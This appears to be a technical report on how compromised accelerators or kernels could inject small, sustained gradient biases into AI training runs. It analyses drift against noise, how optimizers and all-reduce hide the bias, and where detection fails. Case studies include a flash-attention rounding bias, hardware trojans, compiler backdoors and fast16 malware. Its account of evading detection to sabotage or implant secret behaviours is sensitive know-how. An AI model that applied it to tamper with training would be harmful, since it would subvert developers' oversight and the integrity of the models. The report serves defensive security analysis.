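# Small, sustained gradient manipulation by compromised accelerators or kernels

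## How accelerators and kernels produce a training update

Training a large AI model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small steps. The arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs, and a large training run uses thousands of them for weeks or months. Each accelerator runs kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices or computing attention, which a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. Researchers choose the data and the model's design, and mostly trust the chips and kernels to compute correctly.

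Accelerators and kernels sometimes miscalculate a training update, usually by accident, because of a worn circuit or a rounding error, for example. But someone with access to a chip's design or a kernel's code could also cause such an error on purpose, and could keep it so small that no single training step looks unusual. The concern is the combined effect of many thousands of these steps. Much of the theory that might help a defender comes from research on training across many machines, some of which may be untrustworthy. That theory relies on assumptions that may not hold in a datacenter controlled by one developer.

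### One training step

On one chip, a step has the three parts that Hugging Face's guide *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* lists: a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimization step. In the forward pass a language model reads a batch of text and predicts each next word, and a single number, the loss, measures how badly it predicted. The backward pass works back through the same operations and computes the gradient. This is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. The optimizer then moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

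w(t+1) = w(t) − γ · g(t),

where w(t) stands for the parameters (also called weights) at step t, g(t) for the gradient, and γ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The optimizers that developers use for large models also keep running averages of past gradients, such as momentum. These averages make up the optimizer state, and they carry over from one step to the next.

Training on one chip would take far too long, so developers split the work. In data parallelism, the simplest way to split it, each GPU runs the same model and training step on a different slice of the batch, as Google's *Scale JAX training across multiple GPUs* explains. In this report, a worker is a device, or a group of devices if the model is too big for one chip, that computes a gradient on its own share of the data. Workers get different gradients because their data differ. Each gradient is an estimate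 of the true one, with a random error that depends on the worker's data. Averaging the workers' gradients reduces this error, which is called gradient noise.

In pure data parallelism, workers communicate only during the backward pass, when they average gradients (*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*). Every worker then applies the same average to the same weights, so the copies of the model stay identical.

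### How all-reduce hides each worker's gradient

Much of the theory assumes the obvious way to average gradients, which is to collect them on a central server. In the classical model that *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) sets out, every worker sends its gradient to the server, which combines the n gradients, updates the weights and sends the new weights back. Because the server receives each gradient separately, it can compare them and discard one before combining the rest.

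Large datacenter runs generally use all-reduce instead, a network operation that gives every worker the average without any one machine collecting all the inputs. They use it to save bandwidth. *The Life of a Token* (2026) calculates that if each of p GPUs sent its whole gradient, of size M, to all the others, each would send (p − 1) · M. If the GPUs form a ring and pass along one piece at a time, each sends only about 2 · (p − 1)/p · M. With 1,024 GPUs, each sends the equivalent of just under two full gradients instead of 1,023.

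*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) gives an example in which three GPUs arranged in a ring average their gradients. Each GPU cuts its gradient into pieces a, b and c. GPU 0 sends its piece a to GPU 1, which adds its own piece a and sends the sum to GPU 2, which adds its own and now holds the total for a. The totals for b and c build up in the same way at the same time, from different starting points, and end on GPU 0 and GPU 1. The GPUs then pass the totals around the ring until each GPU has all three. Dividing by three gives the average. The same paper describes Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, as using the ring by default for this purpose. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) documents the basic step, in which a GPU receives a partly summed block, adds its local block and sends the result on.

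Each GPU receives only one piece of one neighbor's gradient in raw form. In the ring of three, GPU 1 receives the raw piece a from GPU 0, and everything else that reaches it is already a sum. In a ring of a thousand, a GPU would briefly handle a thousandth of one neighbor's raw gradient, and could attribute nothing else it received to a single worker. By the end of the operation, every GPU has the same total, with no record of what each one contributed. If one contribution was slightly off, every copy of the total contains the error.

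A worker holds its own full gradient in memory just before the all-reduce, and a developer could save it, or a summary of it, at that point. This takes time and storage, and the record would be less useful for security because it would come from the chip under suspicion.

A compromised accelerator or kernel can also corrupt the optimizer step. Many large runs divide the optimizer state among the workers, so each worker updates only its share of the weights and sends the new values to the others. An error in those values reaches every copy of the model without being reduced by averaging.

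### Sustained bias, and two ways it can enter

A one-time bit flip, such as one caused by a cosmic ray, corrupts one number in one step, and later training steps often correct the damage. A sustained bias instead adds a small error in the same direction at every step, so the errors accumulate.

Accidental faults can also be transient or persistent. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied silent data corruption, meaning wrong hardware results that raise no error signal, in ByteDance's GPU clusters. It traced most incidents to defective GPUs that could corrupt one training job after another, rather than to transient errors. Defective GPUs are still a poor model of deliberate bias, because an attacker would want errors that are steadier and much harder to notice. In replays of the workloads that had exposed the faults, some GPUs produced a wrong result every time and others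 as rarely as once in a hundred million replays. The faults caught in live training had typically crashed the job or made the loss jump.

Such an error could come from one compromised accelerator. A single worker, or a small minority, then sends slightly wrong gradients while the others compute correctly. If one worker's error is B per parameter and there are 1,000 workers, the average moves by only B/1,000. The faulty worker's output also differs from the rest, which in principle lets a defender detect it. Zheng and colleagues use this difference to find defective GPUs. They feed the same batch to two halves of a cluster, with every source of randomness fixed, and look for where the bits disagree.

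The error could also come from one compromised kernel. Developers install the same kernels on every machine, so every worker makes the same mistake, and this shared error moves the average by the full B. Two halves of the cluster that process the same batch produce bit-identical wrong results, so comparing workers with one another does not reveal the error, however many workers there are. To detect it, a defender would need a reference that does not run the same code.

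The number of workers that share a fault matters more here than whether the fault is in hardware or software. A malicious circuit that someone added to a chip's design would be present in every chip of that model, so it would behave like a bad kernel. If an intruder altered a kernel on only one machine, the effect would resemble that of a bad chip. "Accelerator" and "kernel" are convenient names for the typical cases of isolated and shared faults.

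The 2025 survey *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* says that a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, in a GPU or TPU could allow model corruption and backdoor insertion. Laboratory demonstrations have targeted models already in use, not models in training. *Evil from Within* (2023) describes a trojan placed in a commercial machine-learning accelerator. The trojan stayed dormant until it detected its target, a traffic-sign classifier, and then replaced 30 of the model's parameters (0.069%). This made the system misread signs that carried a chosen mark, even though the model file and all the software were clean.

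On the software side, *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) studies compilers, the programs that translate a model into low-level code for a particular chip. The researchers prepared models that behaved normally before compilation but responded to a hidden trigger every time afterwards, across six models and three compilers. The attack used uncompromised compilers and exploited the tiny numerical differences that ordinary compilation introduces. This is evidence that very small low-level deviations can affect a model's behavior, but it doesn't show whether a malicious kernel could steer a whole training run.

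### Degrading a model or implanting a behavior

An attacker might want to sabotage a model or subvert it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines model sabotage as degrading a model's capabilities or performance, and model subversion as embedding malicious behavior so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. Subversion includes broad political bias, backdoors (hidden behavior that appears only when the model meets a chosen trigger) and what the report calls sophisticated secret loyalties, where a model would scheme for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the abilities for sophisticated secret loyalties but may soon have them.

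Sabotage looks easier than implanting a behavior through gradient tampering. Any error that makes the model worse, or makes the run unstable and expensive, is enough for sabotage. To implant a behavior, the error has to push the weights toward one particular outcome, and the right direction changes as the weights change. A chip or kernel processes blocks of numbers and has no ready information about what they represent in the model. This suggests that implanting a behavior this way would take much more knowledge of the target, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

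Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main danger. They rate direct tampering with weights lower because it is easy to spot. Adding noise to the weights makes the loss jump, and developers can compare the jump with saved checkpoints. This reasoning assumes a sudden change. A bias that acts from early in the run is present in all the later checkpoints, and the developer has no clean loss curve for comparison. Their report leaves out attacks on training infrastructure that slow AI development, though it calls them "quite plausible", especially in an arms race between the United States and China. In a separate essay, Banerjee warns that some sabotage could hurt a model in real use without lowering its benchmark scores, and that when a score does fall, it may be hard to work out why.

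### Whether anyone has done it

There appears to be no publicly known case of someone deliberately using a chip or kernel to bias an AI model's training. A non-exhaustive search found only related cases.

In the closest case within AI, ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). The case did not involve hardware or, as far as the reports go, any subtle bias. The company called online rumors of damage across more than 8,000 GPUs exaggerated (TechNode, 2024). It then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, alleging that the intern had tampered with code in June and July 2024 out of discontent over how the company allocated resources (a later TechNode report, 2024). These were ByteDance's allegations, but they at least indicate that an insider with ordinary access can be in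 a position to disturb a training run.

A much older case from outside AI is closer in method. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from about 2005 that altered the floating-point arithmetic of engineering software as the program loaded into memory, making its calculations systematically wrong. Symantec's *Fast16* then identified the targets as two simulation packages, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and the purpose as almost certainly the disruption of nuclear weapons research. In one mechanism, the tampering began only when the simulated material passed a density of 30 g/cm³, which uranium reaches only under the compression of an implosion. The malware then gradually lowered the computed stress toward 1% of its true value. SentinelOne had described the errors as small, but by Symantec's account they could grow large. The attackers also seem to have added support for an older version of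 the software after a newer one, which leads Symantec's analysts to suspect that users sometimes noticed odd results and went back to the older version.

The malware fast16, from some twenty years ago, is most relevant to datacenters because of how it spread. Repeating a calculation on a second, clean computer would have exposed the tampering. To defeat this cross-check, fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same network, which made a second computer more likely to give the same wrong answer.

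Symantec does not know whether a modern version exists. No one publicly described the malware for about two decades, so the lack of a known case in AI training is weak evidence that there has been none. Banerjee makes the same point about state sabotage generally, noting that few examples are public but that outsiders would never hear about the successful ones. However, Banerjee and Aarne think that states have had little reason so far to sabotage AI models, and expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons development.

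### The Byzantine fault model

Researchers who study untrustworthy workers usually start from the Byzantine fault model, in which a faulty worker may send anything, through malfunction or malice. By convention, it may also know what every other worker sends and which rule combines the results. *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient* (2023) explains that a method that survives such an opponent will also survive weaker ones. A single Byzantine worker can control a plain average. If there are n workers and the others' gradients add up to S, it can send n · u − S to make the average equal any u it chooses. *ByzShield* (2020) credits Blanchard and colleagues (2017) with showing that no linear way of combining gradients can withstand even one faulty worker. The usual remedy is robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule, such as a median, that limits how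 much a minority of Byzantine workers can affect the result.

These methods assume that more than half of the workers are honest, because a rule that uses only the submitted gradients cannot otherwise tell which ones are correct. One compromised accelerator among a thousand easily satisfies this assumption, but the rule is hard to apply because it needs the individual gradients, which all-reduce never collects in one place. A compromised kernel violates the assumption because every worker runs its assigned code faithfully and still produces a gradient that is wrong by the same B. The median of those gradients is therefore also shifted by B.

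## How a small repeated bias adds up in weights and optimizer state

At any single step, a sustained bias may be far smaller than the gradient noise. Over a long run, its total effect grows relative to that of the noise, because errors that always point the same way add up faster than errors that point in random directions.

### Drift and noise over T steps

Take a single parameter, and suppose that one of the n workers adds B to its gradient at every step. Averaging divides the error by n, so each step moves the weight too far by γB/n, always in the same direction. After T steps the error in the weight is

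drift = γ · T · B/n.

Gradient noise also pushes the weight off course. The average of n independent errors, each with standard deviation s, has a standard deviation of s/√n. These errors point up about as often as down, so over many steps they partly cancel. Their variances add, which means that the standard deviation of the total grows only as the square root of the number of steps:

noise = γ · s · √(T/n).

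The learning rate γ scales both the drift and the noise, so it cancels when the two are compared. The drift matches the noise in size after n(s/B)² steps and exceeds it from then on.

A defender who kept a running sum of each worker's own gradients would notice the bias much earlier. The biased worker's sum contains an error of T · B, with no dilution, and noise of s · √T, so the two are equal after (s/B)² steps. It also contains the true gradient, but that part is common to all workers, so the defender can remove it by subtracting a typical worker's sum.

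With 1,024 workers and a bias of a tenth of the gradient noise (B = 0.1s), the bias overtakes the noise after 102,400 steps in the weights, but after only 100 steps in a running sum of the compromised worker's own gradients. A defender who tracked that sum could detect the bias about a thousand times sooner than in the weights. Ordinary runs don't provide this evidence, because all-reduce doesn't keep a separate sum for each worker.

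If a kernel biases all n workers, the average gradient shifts by the full bias B, while averaging still reduces the noise to s/√n. The accumulated bias therefore overtakes the accumulated noise after (s/B)²/n steps. Although adding workers dilutes an isolated error, it makes a shared error stand out sooner in the weights because it reduces the noise.

| Who is biased | Where the bias accumulates | Steps until it equals the noise | B = 0.1s, n = 1,024 | B = 0.001s, n = 1,024 |
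|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | That worker's summed gradients | (s/B)² | 100 | 1 million |
| One worker | The weights | n(s/B)² | 102,400 | about 1 billion |
| All workers | The weights | (s/B)²/n | less than 1 | about 977 |

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, with 736 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or about 1.66 million steps. A bias of 0.001s in one of 1,024 workers would take more than 600 runs of that length to exceed the noise in the weights, while the same bias in every worker would take less than a thousandth of one run. If k of n workers share a bias B, it takes n(s/B)²/k² steps to exceed the noise, so 32 compromised workers out of 1,024 reduce this to (s/B)² steps.

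The growth rates appear in research on Byzantine workers. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small image classifier on ten workers and tracked how far each worker's summed gradients moved from a typical worker's sum. The distance grew roughly as √T for an honest worker, but in proportion to T for a worker that began to shift its gradients after half a pass through the data, from that point on. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, also describe how perturbations too small to detect in one round accumulate, and prove that rules that use no information from earlier rounds cannot fully prevent this.

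The crossing times come from a simple model, which assumes that the noise is independent from step to step, that the loss is flat, so nothing pushes the weight back, and that the defender knows which direction to examine. The last assumption favors the defender. If the bias affects only one of d parameters and the defender measures the overall length of the summed gradient error, the bias takes d times as long to match the noise, and d may be in the billions. One standard deviation is also too little to justify an accusation, since two or three of 1,024 honest workers would exceed even three standard deviations by chance. A threshold of five standard deviations would take 25 times as many steps to reach, or 2,500 instead of 100 in the first example.

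The crossing time is when the drift becomes larger than the random wandering that training already tolerates, not when the model becomes worse. A drift beyond that size may be harmless, and a smaller one might do harm if it moves many parameters in a coordinated way.

### Evidence from rounding and from injected faults

Rounding shows how bias and random error accumulate differently. The 4-bit format in NVIDIA's run can represent 2 and 3 but nothing between them (before scaling). Rounding to the nearest value always turns 2.4 into 2, an error of −0.4. Stochastic rounding gives 3 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6, so the result is correct on average, although the typical error on a single number is larger, about 0.49. Over 100 roundings of 2.4, the errors add up to −40 with nearest rounding, but typically to only about 5 in either direction with stochastic rounding.

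Although stochastic rounding makes larger errors than nearest rounding, its errors are random, and it works better in training, at least for gradients. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) finds that the bias of nearest rounding harms low-precision training. When NVIDIA's researchers stopped using stochastic rounding on the gradients of their 12-billion-parameter model after 3.43 trillion tokens, the model converged worse. They recommend nearest rounding in the forward pass, because stochastic rounding only adds error there. A rounding bias also caused the failure in flash attention, a widely used attention kernel, that ruined training runs.

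Experiments with deliberately injected faults show how much repetition matters, but they show this only for large errors. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits inside matrix multiplications while a 60-million-parameter language model trained for 1,000 steps on one GPU. The final loss was 4.30 without faults, 4.30 with faults in one step out of a thousand, 4.33 with one in a hundred, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with faults at every step. The researchers explain that the optimizer recovers between occasional faults but cannot when every update is wrong. In a related test, they started a fault at step 500 and kept it active for one to nine consecutive steps. The final loss rose steadily with the duration, from 4.30 to 4.35.

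These flips were in the exponent, where a flip can change a number's size many times over. Flips in the mantissa, which holds a number's digits, had no noticeable effect on the loss, but that isn't much reassurance about a sustained bias. Flipping a bit raises some numbers and lowers others, depending on the bit's original value, so the errors probably behave more like noise than like a consistent bias. The test also lasted only 1,000 steps.

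### How curvature limits the drift

In real training the loss isn't flat in every direction. If a weight moves away from its best value, the gradient usually pushes it back, and the push gets stronger with distance. The simplest example is a quadratic loss,

L(w) = ½ · λ · (w − w*)²,

where w* is the best value and λ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. The true gradient is λ(w − w*). Suppose the averaged gradient also contains a constant error b, equal to B/n for one biased worker and B for a shared error. Training then settles where λ(w − w*) + b = 0, which puts the weight at a distance b/λ from its best value. Substituting this distance into the loss gives a permanent cost of b²/2λ.

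The weight takes on the order of 1/(γλ) steps to settle. With b = 0.001, γ = 0.001 and λ = 1, it settles within a few thousand steps, 0.001 from the minimum, and the loss is 0.0000005 higher than at the minimum. If λ is 0.01, the distance and the increase in loss are both a hundred times larger, but settling takes hundreds of thousands of steps. If the direction is so flat that the run ends before the weight settles, the weight keeps drifting until the end, as in the flat model.

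Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove a more general version. Training with a bounded bias can in general only reach the neighborhood of a solution, and it can stop where the true gradient is equal and opposite to the bias. Under a condition on the loss that a quadratic satisfies, their upper bound on the remaining error has a noise term and a bias term. Lowering the learning rate, as is usual late in training, shrinks the noise term but does not change the bias term, which matches b²/2λ for the quadratic.

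They also give an example with no resting point. The loss rises in a straight line away from its minimum, with a slope of 1, and the bias pushes uphill with a strength of 2. Because the slope never gets steeper, it never balances the bias, and the weight keeps moving uphill indefinitely at any learning rate. The bias in this example is twice the true gradient. In a completely flat direction, even an arbitrarily small bias would cause unlimited drift, though the loss would not rise.

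Flat directions are therefore the most exposed, and a developer who watches the loss is least likely to notice drift along them. Moving a weight by a distance D raises the training loss by ½λD², which is close to zero when the curvature λ is small. Researchers generally think that large neural networks have many nearly flat directions. Drift along them could be harmless because it barely changes the training loss, but it may still affect how the model handles inputs that are rare in the training data.

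### Momentum keeps the bias and reduces the noise

Most large runs don't apply the gradient directly. At each step the optimizer first averages it into the momentum, m:

m(t) = β₁ · m(t−1) + (1 − β₁) · g(t).

The decay rate β₁ is commonly 0.9. At that value, a single disturbance shrinks by 10% at each step and falls to a tenth of its original size in about 22 steps. A repeated bias builds up because each step adds to it, reaching about 90% of its full size b in the same 22 steps and then continuing toward b.

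At a decay rate of 0.9, this average reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to about 23% of that of a single gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that averaging over time reduces the variance of honest workers but leaves a perturbation that repeats at every step, making the perturbation easier to see. Their defense uses this by having each worker keep its own momentum. In ordinary data-parallel training, the optimizer computes momentum from the averaged gradient, so its state contains no record of any individual worker. Ordinary momentum also doesn't change the crossing times in the weights much, because it only spreads each gradient over several updates. Over a long run, both the bias and the noise still reach the weights in full.

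### Adam measures the bias against the noise

*Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists 28 leading language models, and wherever the developers have disclosed the optimizer, it is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Adam keeps momentum and also a second running average, v, of the squared gradient. Leaving out a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rules are

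v(t) = β₂ · v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) · g(t)²,

w(t+1) = w(t) − γ · m(t)/√v(t).

*Adam* (2014), which introduced the method, somewhat loosely calls m/√v a signal-to-noise ratio. Multiplying all gradients by a constant scales m and √v equally, so the step doesn't change. The learning rate roughly limits how far a weight can move in one step. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) similarly describes steps as shrinking when noise dominates the gradient and growing toward their full size as the uncertainty falls.

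Late in training, the gradient of a typical parameter is mostly noise, so √v is close to the noise in the averaged gradient, s/√n. A steady bias b then moves the weight by about γ · b√n/s per step. For one worker out of 1,024 with B = 0.1s, this movement is 0.3% of the learning rate. For a shared error a hundred times smaller, B = 0.001s, it is 3.2%. Only the bias's size relative to the noise matters, so a tiny error in a parameter with very little gradient noise can move the weight as much as a much larger error elsewhere. A bias at 3.2% of the noise increases v by only about 0.1%, too little to slow the movement noticeably.

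Errors can also do damage through v without having a consistent direction. Large errors that alternate in sign cancel in m, but their squares are all positive and accumulate in v. If v becomes four times too large, the affected parameter learns at half speed. In an extreme case, Altenbernd and colleagues turned off gradient clipping, and one corrupted gradient drove v to infinity. The affected parameters stopped changing, and training stalled.

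The decay rate determines how long such an error lasts. *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) simulated Adam on random gradients with a mean of 0.1 and inserted one gradient of size 10 at step 30. Momentum, with a decay rate of 0.9, took about 50 steps to recover. The second moment, v, with a rate of 0.999, still showed the effect more than 200 steps later. At that rate, an excess in v takes about 2,300 steps to fall to a tenth of its original size. NVIDIA's run used 0.95, at which the same drop takes 45 steps.

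### Weight decay gives the weights a limited memory

AdamW, the most common variant of Adam for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey et al., 2025) builds on an earlier observation that this makes the weights a moving average of past updates. The average spans roughly 1/(learning rate × weight decay) steps. In the paper's experiments, the best span was about the length of the whole run at one token per parameter, and about 1% of the run at 1,000 tokens per parameter. The paper notes that this description is formally incomplete, because each update depends on earlier weights, but it predicted the results well.

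NVIDIA's learning rate of 0.00045 and weight decay of 0.1 give a memory of about 22,000 steps, or 1.3% of the run. Drift and noise both level off on that timescale, and their ratio settles at the value the flat model would reach after twice the memory, about 44,000 steps. With 1,024 workers on these settings, a bias of 0.1s in one worker would never overtake the noise in the weights, because that would take 102,400 steps in the flat model. Its drift would level off at about two-thirds of the noise. A shared bias of 0.001s would overtake the noise early and settle at almost seven times its size. So weight decay can contain a weak isolated error but does little against a shared one. This limit also weakens toward the end of training, when the falling learning rate lengthens the memory.

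### Clipping acts only on large gradients

Gradient clipping guards against spikes. If the gradient's overall length exceeds a threshold, the optimizer scales the whole gradient down to that length. Altenbernd and colleagues found that clipping contained most of the severe faults they studied, although some still caused bumps in the loss.

A small bias barely changes the gradient's length. If the bias is 3.2% of the noise in every parameter, it adds at most 0.05% to the length. Even when something else triggers clipping, such as an unusual batch, clipping multiplies the bias and the true gradient by the same factor, so the direction stays wrong by the same proportion. The fault detector that Altenbernd and colleagues propose has a similar limitation. It checks for jumps in update size between steps, and a constant bias produces none after it begins.

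Clipping can make one kind of fault worse. If a corrupted gradient has infinite length, the scaling factor becomes zero, so the optimizer discards the gradient for that step and continues on momentum alone. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that one bad worker in a distributed run could waste the work of thousands of others this way. They didn't test this, and such sabotage would be easier to notice than a small bias.

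### Split optimizer state has one owner for each piece

Adam's running averages take a lot of memory, so many large runs divide them among the workers. *ZeRO* (2019) introduced the method. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 devices, dividing the optimizer state alone cuts memory per device from 120 GB to 31.4 GB. *Canzona* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Megatron, a widely used training framework.

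The three GPUs in the ring would stop halfway through the all-reduce, when each holds the total for one piece of the gradient, and then pass around updated weights instead of totals.

If the worker that owns a piece of the weights adds an error B to the averaged gradient before updating, the error enters those weights undiluted. One compromised accelerator among 1,024 can then bias its own share of the weights as much as a compromised kernel biases all of them, and a bias of 0.001s overtakes the noise in about 977 steps instead of a billion. In a model with 12 billion parameters, that share is nearly 12 million. Across the whole model, the error vector is also √n, or 32, times as long as the one the same chip could cause by adding B to its own gradient before averaging.

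Comparing gradients does not reveal an error in the optimizer step, because every gradient is correct. If each worker runs the full optimizer on its own copy of the weights, a single bad chip ends up with different weights from the others. Altenbernd and colleagues cite earlier advice to run training deterministically and compare checksums of the weights and optimizer state across copies, which would catch such a chip. When the optimizer state is split across workers, each piece exists in only one place, so there is no second copy to compare it with. Every worker also receives the same wrong weights from the worker that holds that piece, so the checksums of the weights match.

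A defender has to recompute the update. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that does this as one of its checks before long training runs. It takes the gradients that the training software produced, recalculates the optimizer's update in 64-bit arithmetic, and compares the two updates. Across three frameworks and five models, the whole system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, meaning that training continued without an error message while the loss kept falling. The system is meant to find bugs, and because it runs before training, it would miss a chip that misbehaves only later. The comparison also has to allow for rounding, so a bias smaller than that allowance would pass at every step and still add up. To catch it, the defender would also need to keep the signed differences and check whether they average to zero.

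## A rounding bias in flash attention that wrecked training

Flash attention, a widely used kernel, was the source of a well-documented accident in which a shared error built up during training. For more than two years, people training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, reported runs in which the loss fell normally for several thousand steps and then exploded. These runs used flash attention in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Switching to standard attention or to 32-bit numbers (FP32) prevented the failures but made training less efficient. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traces the explosion to ordinary rounding errors that kept pushing the weights in the same direction.

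Flash attention computes the same function as standard attention, but it processes the text in blocks, so it never stores a full table with one score for every pair of tokens (words or parts of words). Large language models are usually trained in BF16, a number format that covers the same range as FP32 but keeps only 7 bits of each number's fraction, or between two and three decimal digits.

### Why the rounding errors point the same way

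For each token, attention computes scores for all tokens up to that point by multiplying its query with each of their keys. It turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the tokens' values, which are lists with one number per feature. To avoid overflow, the kernel subtracts the highest score from all the scores before taking exponentials, so the token with the highest score gets a provisional weight of exp(0) = 1 and the others get less. At the end, the kernel divides by the sum of the weights.

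BF16 has so few digits that two scores can tie for highest, and then both tokens get a weight of exactly 1. Multiplying by 1 leaves their values unchanged, so they still have 7-bit fractions. When the sum of two such values of similar size carries into an extra bit, it is either a number BF16 can represent or exactly halfway between two. On its own, a halfway sum would round up about as often as down. But the kernel also adds small contributions from other tokens. In the features that caused the trouble, the values were mostly negative, so these contributions made halfway sums round to the more negative neighbor. When the two large values added up to a representable number, rounding only dropped the small contributions. This caused a much smaller error in the positive direction, so the negative errors dominated.

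Qiu and Yao work through one addition. The leading digits of the two numbers add up to −4.703125, exactly halfway between the BF16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875. The smaller digits bring the true sum to about −4.70399, which rounds to −4.71875. The error is about −0.0148, or 0.3% of the result. Correct BF16 rounding can be off by up to 0.4%, so anyone who checked this addition alone would find nothing wrong.

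### How the error reaches the weights

In the backward pass, flash attention computes a number called δ for each token. It multiplies the token's attention output by that output's gradient, feature by feature, and adds up the products. In the affected features, the output was slightly too negative and the gradient was also negative, so δ was too large.

Qiu and Yao derive what this does to the weights that produce the queries:

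correct gradient − computed gradient = α · Σ e(T) · M(T).

The sum runs over all tokens T, α is a constant, and e(T) is the error in δ for token T. M(T) is a matrix built from the token's input and the average of the keys it attends to. If e(T) were positive as often as negative, or if the matrices differed enough from token to token, the errors would mostly cancel.

Neither was the case. The matrices had the same few dominant columns for tokens far apart in the text (50 and 718) and at different training steps (6,610 and 6,619). From step 6,580 to step 6,680, shortly before the explosion, the accumulated error in δ was consistently positive. Each step therefore added roughly the same matrix to the error, so the error could grow in proportion to the number of steps. The query weights became abnormally large, then the activations (the numbers passing between layers) did too, and finally the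 loss exploded. Tied scores had begun to become more common before the loss rose, at around step 7,000.

This bias was less steady than a constant B. It depended on tied scores, mostly negative values and similar matrices. The ties, at least, became more frequent as training went on, so a test of the kernel at the start of the run might have found little or no bias.

### Tracing the failure to one multiplication

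To find the cause, Qiu and Yao recorded the exact sequence of data from a failed run and replayed it while changing one part of the calculation at a time. The model had 12 layers, each running 12 attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. They used an early-warning measure to identify failing configurations quickly.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Process the whole text at once instead of in blocks | Still fails |
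| Use flash attention only in layer 2 | Still fails |
| Use standard attention in layer 2 and flash attention elsewhere | Stable |
| Compute δ with an equivalent formula that doesn't use the saved output | Stable |
| Compute the attention output in FP32 | Stable |
| Compute the output in FP32 for six heads only | Stable |
| Compute only the product of provisional weights and values in FP32 | Stable |

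They chose layer 2 and the six heads because the query weights there had grown unusually large. The last test narrowed the cause to one matrix multiplication.

They then fixed the problem without using higher precision. When the highest score in a row is tied, their modified softmax (the step that turns scores into weights) subtracts a multiple of that score, such as twice its value, if the score is positive, and nothing if it is negative. This keeps every provisional weight below 1. In exact arithmetic the final weights don't change, because the division at the end cancels whatever the kernel subtracted. Subtracting a small fixed amount did not work, because it caused another consistent rounding error. With the modified softmax, GPT-2 trained stably for 600,000 steps with either AdamW or Muon, and a larger GPT-2 model trained stably for 100,000 steps with AdamW.

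### Why comparing workers would not have helped

The four GPUs in these experiments all ran the same kernel, so they shared the error. Taking a median across the GPUs would not have removed it, and comparing them would not have revealed it. Qiu and Yao report consistent findings on two kinds of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and the RTX 4090, and on Huawei's Ascend 910B, so a developer who repeated the run on another company's chips might have seen the same failure. The bias came from the number format and the algorithm, which all three chips shared. Some attacks would be easier to catch by switching chips, because an attacker who altered a kernel for Nvidia GPUs would not automatically have altered Huawei's version.

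Users could see from the exploding loss that something was wrong, but not what. Qiu and Yao found the cause only when they compared BF16 results with FP32 ones, and they were working back from a visible failure, which a careful attacker would avoid causing.

The study also examines only one failure in GPT-2, and Qiu and Yao say that larger models and other formats need further work. They did find tied scores and similar error matrices in the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, but they don't predict that it would fail. Because nobody designed this bias, the case provides little evidence about whether an attacker could steer a model toward a chosen behavior.

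### Wrong gradients in a run that looks healthy

A later failure caused no overflow and no crash. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens using FlashAttention-3, a newer version of the kernel. Training looked normal for the first 25 billion tokens, but then the length of the gradient grew a thousandfold. The loss ended 0.2 nats (the usual unit of loss) above that of an otherwise identical run with FP32 attention.

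They froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed the backward pass of attention in FP32 for just two of the 24 layers, leaving the forward pass bit-for-bit identical. The typical length of the gradient fell from 5,354 to 18, so almost all of the gradient had been numerical error. Much of the error came through δ, as in GPT-2, but here the inaccurate output came from a shortcut that merges two softmax operations into one rounded step. Developers already knew about this shortcut, and FlashAttention-2 had an optional fix, but it was off by default and was never added to FlashAttention-3.

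After Chen and colleagues repaired the shortcut, training stayed stable to the end, but some gradients were still badly wrong. On inputs saved from the two worst layers of the failed run, the repaired kernel's query gradients had a median relative error of 219%. In the repaired run, attention scores in those layers typically reached 40,000 to 50,000, compared with under 10 in a run with accurate gradients. Yet the overall gradient norm looked normal, and the loss was only 0.01 to 0.02 nats higher than with FP32 attention. A developer who couldn't compare against the FP32 run would have had little reason to suspect the kernel.

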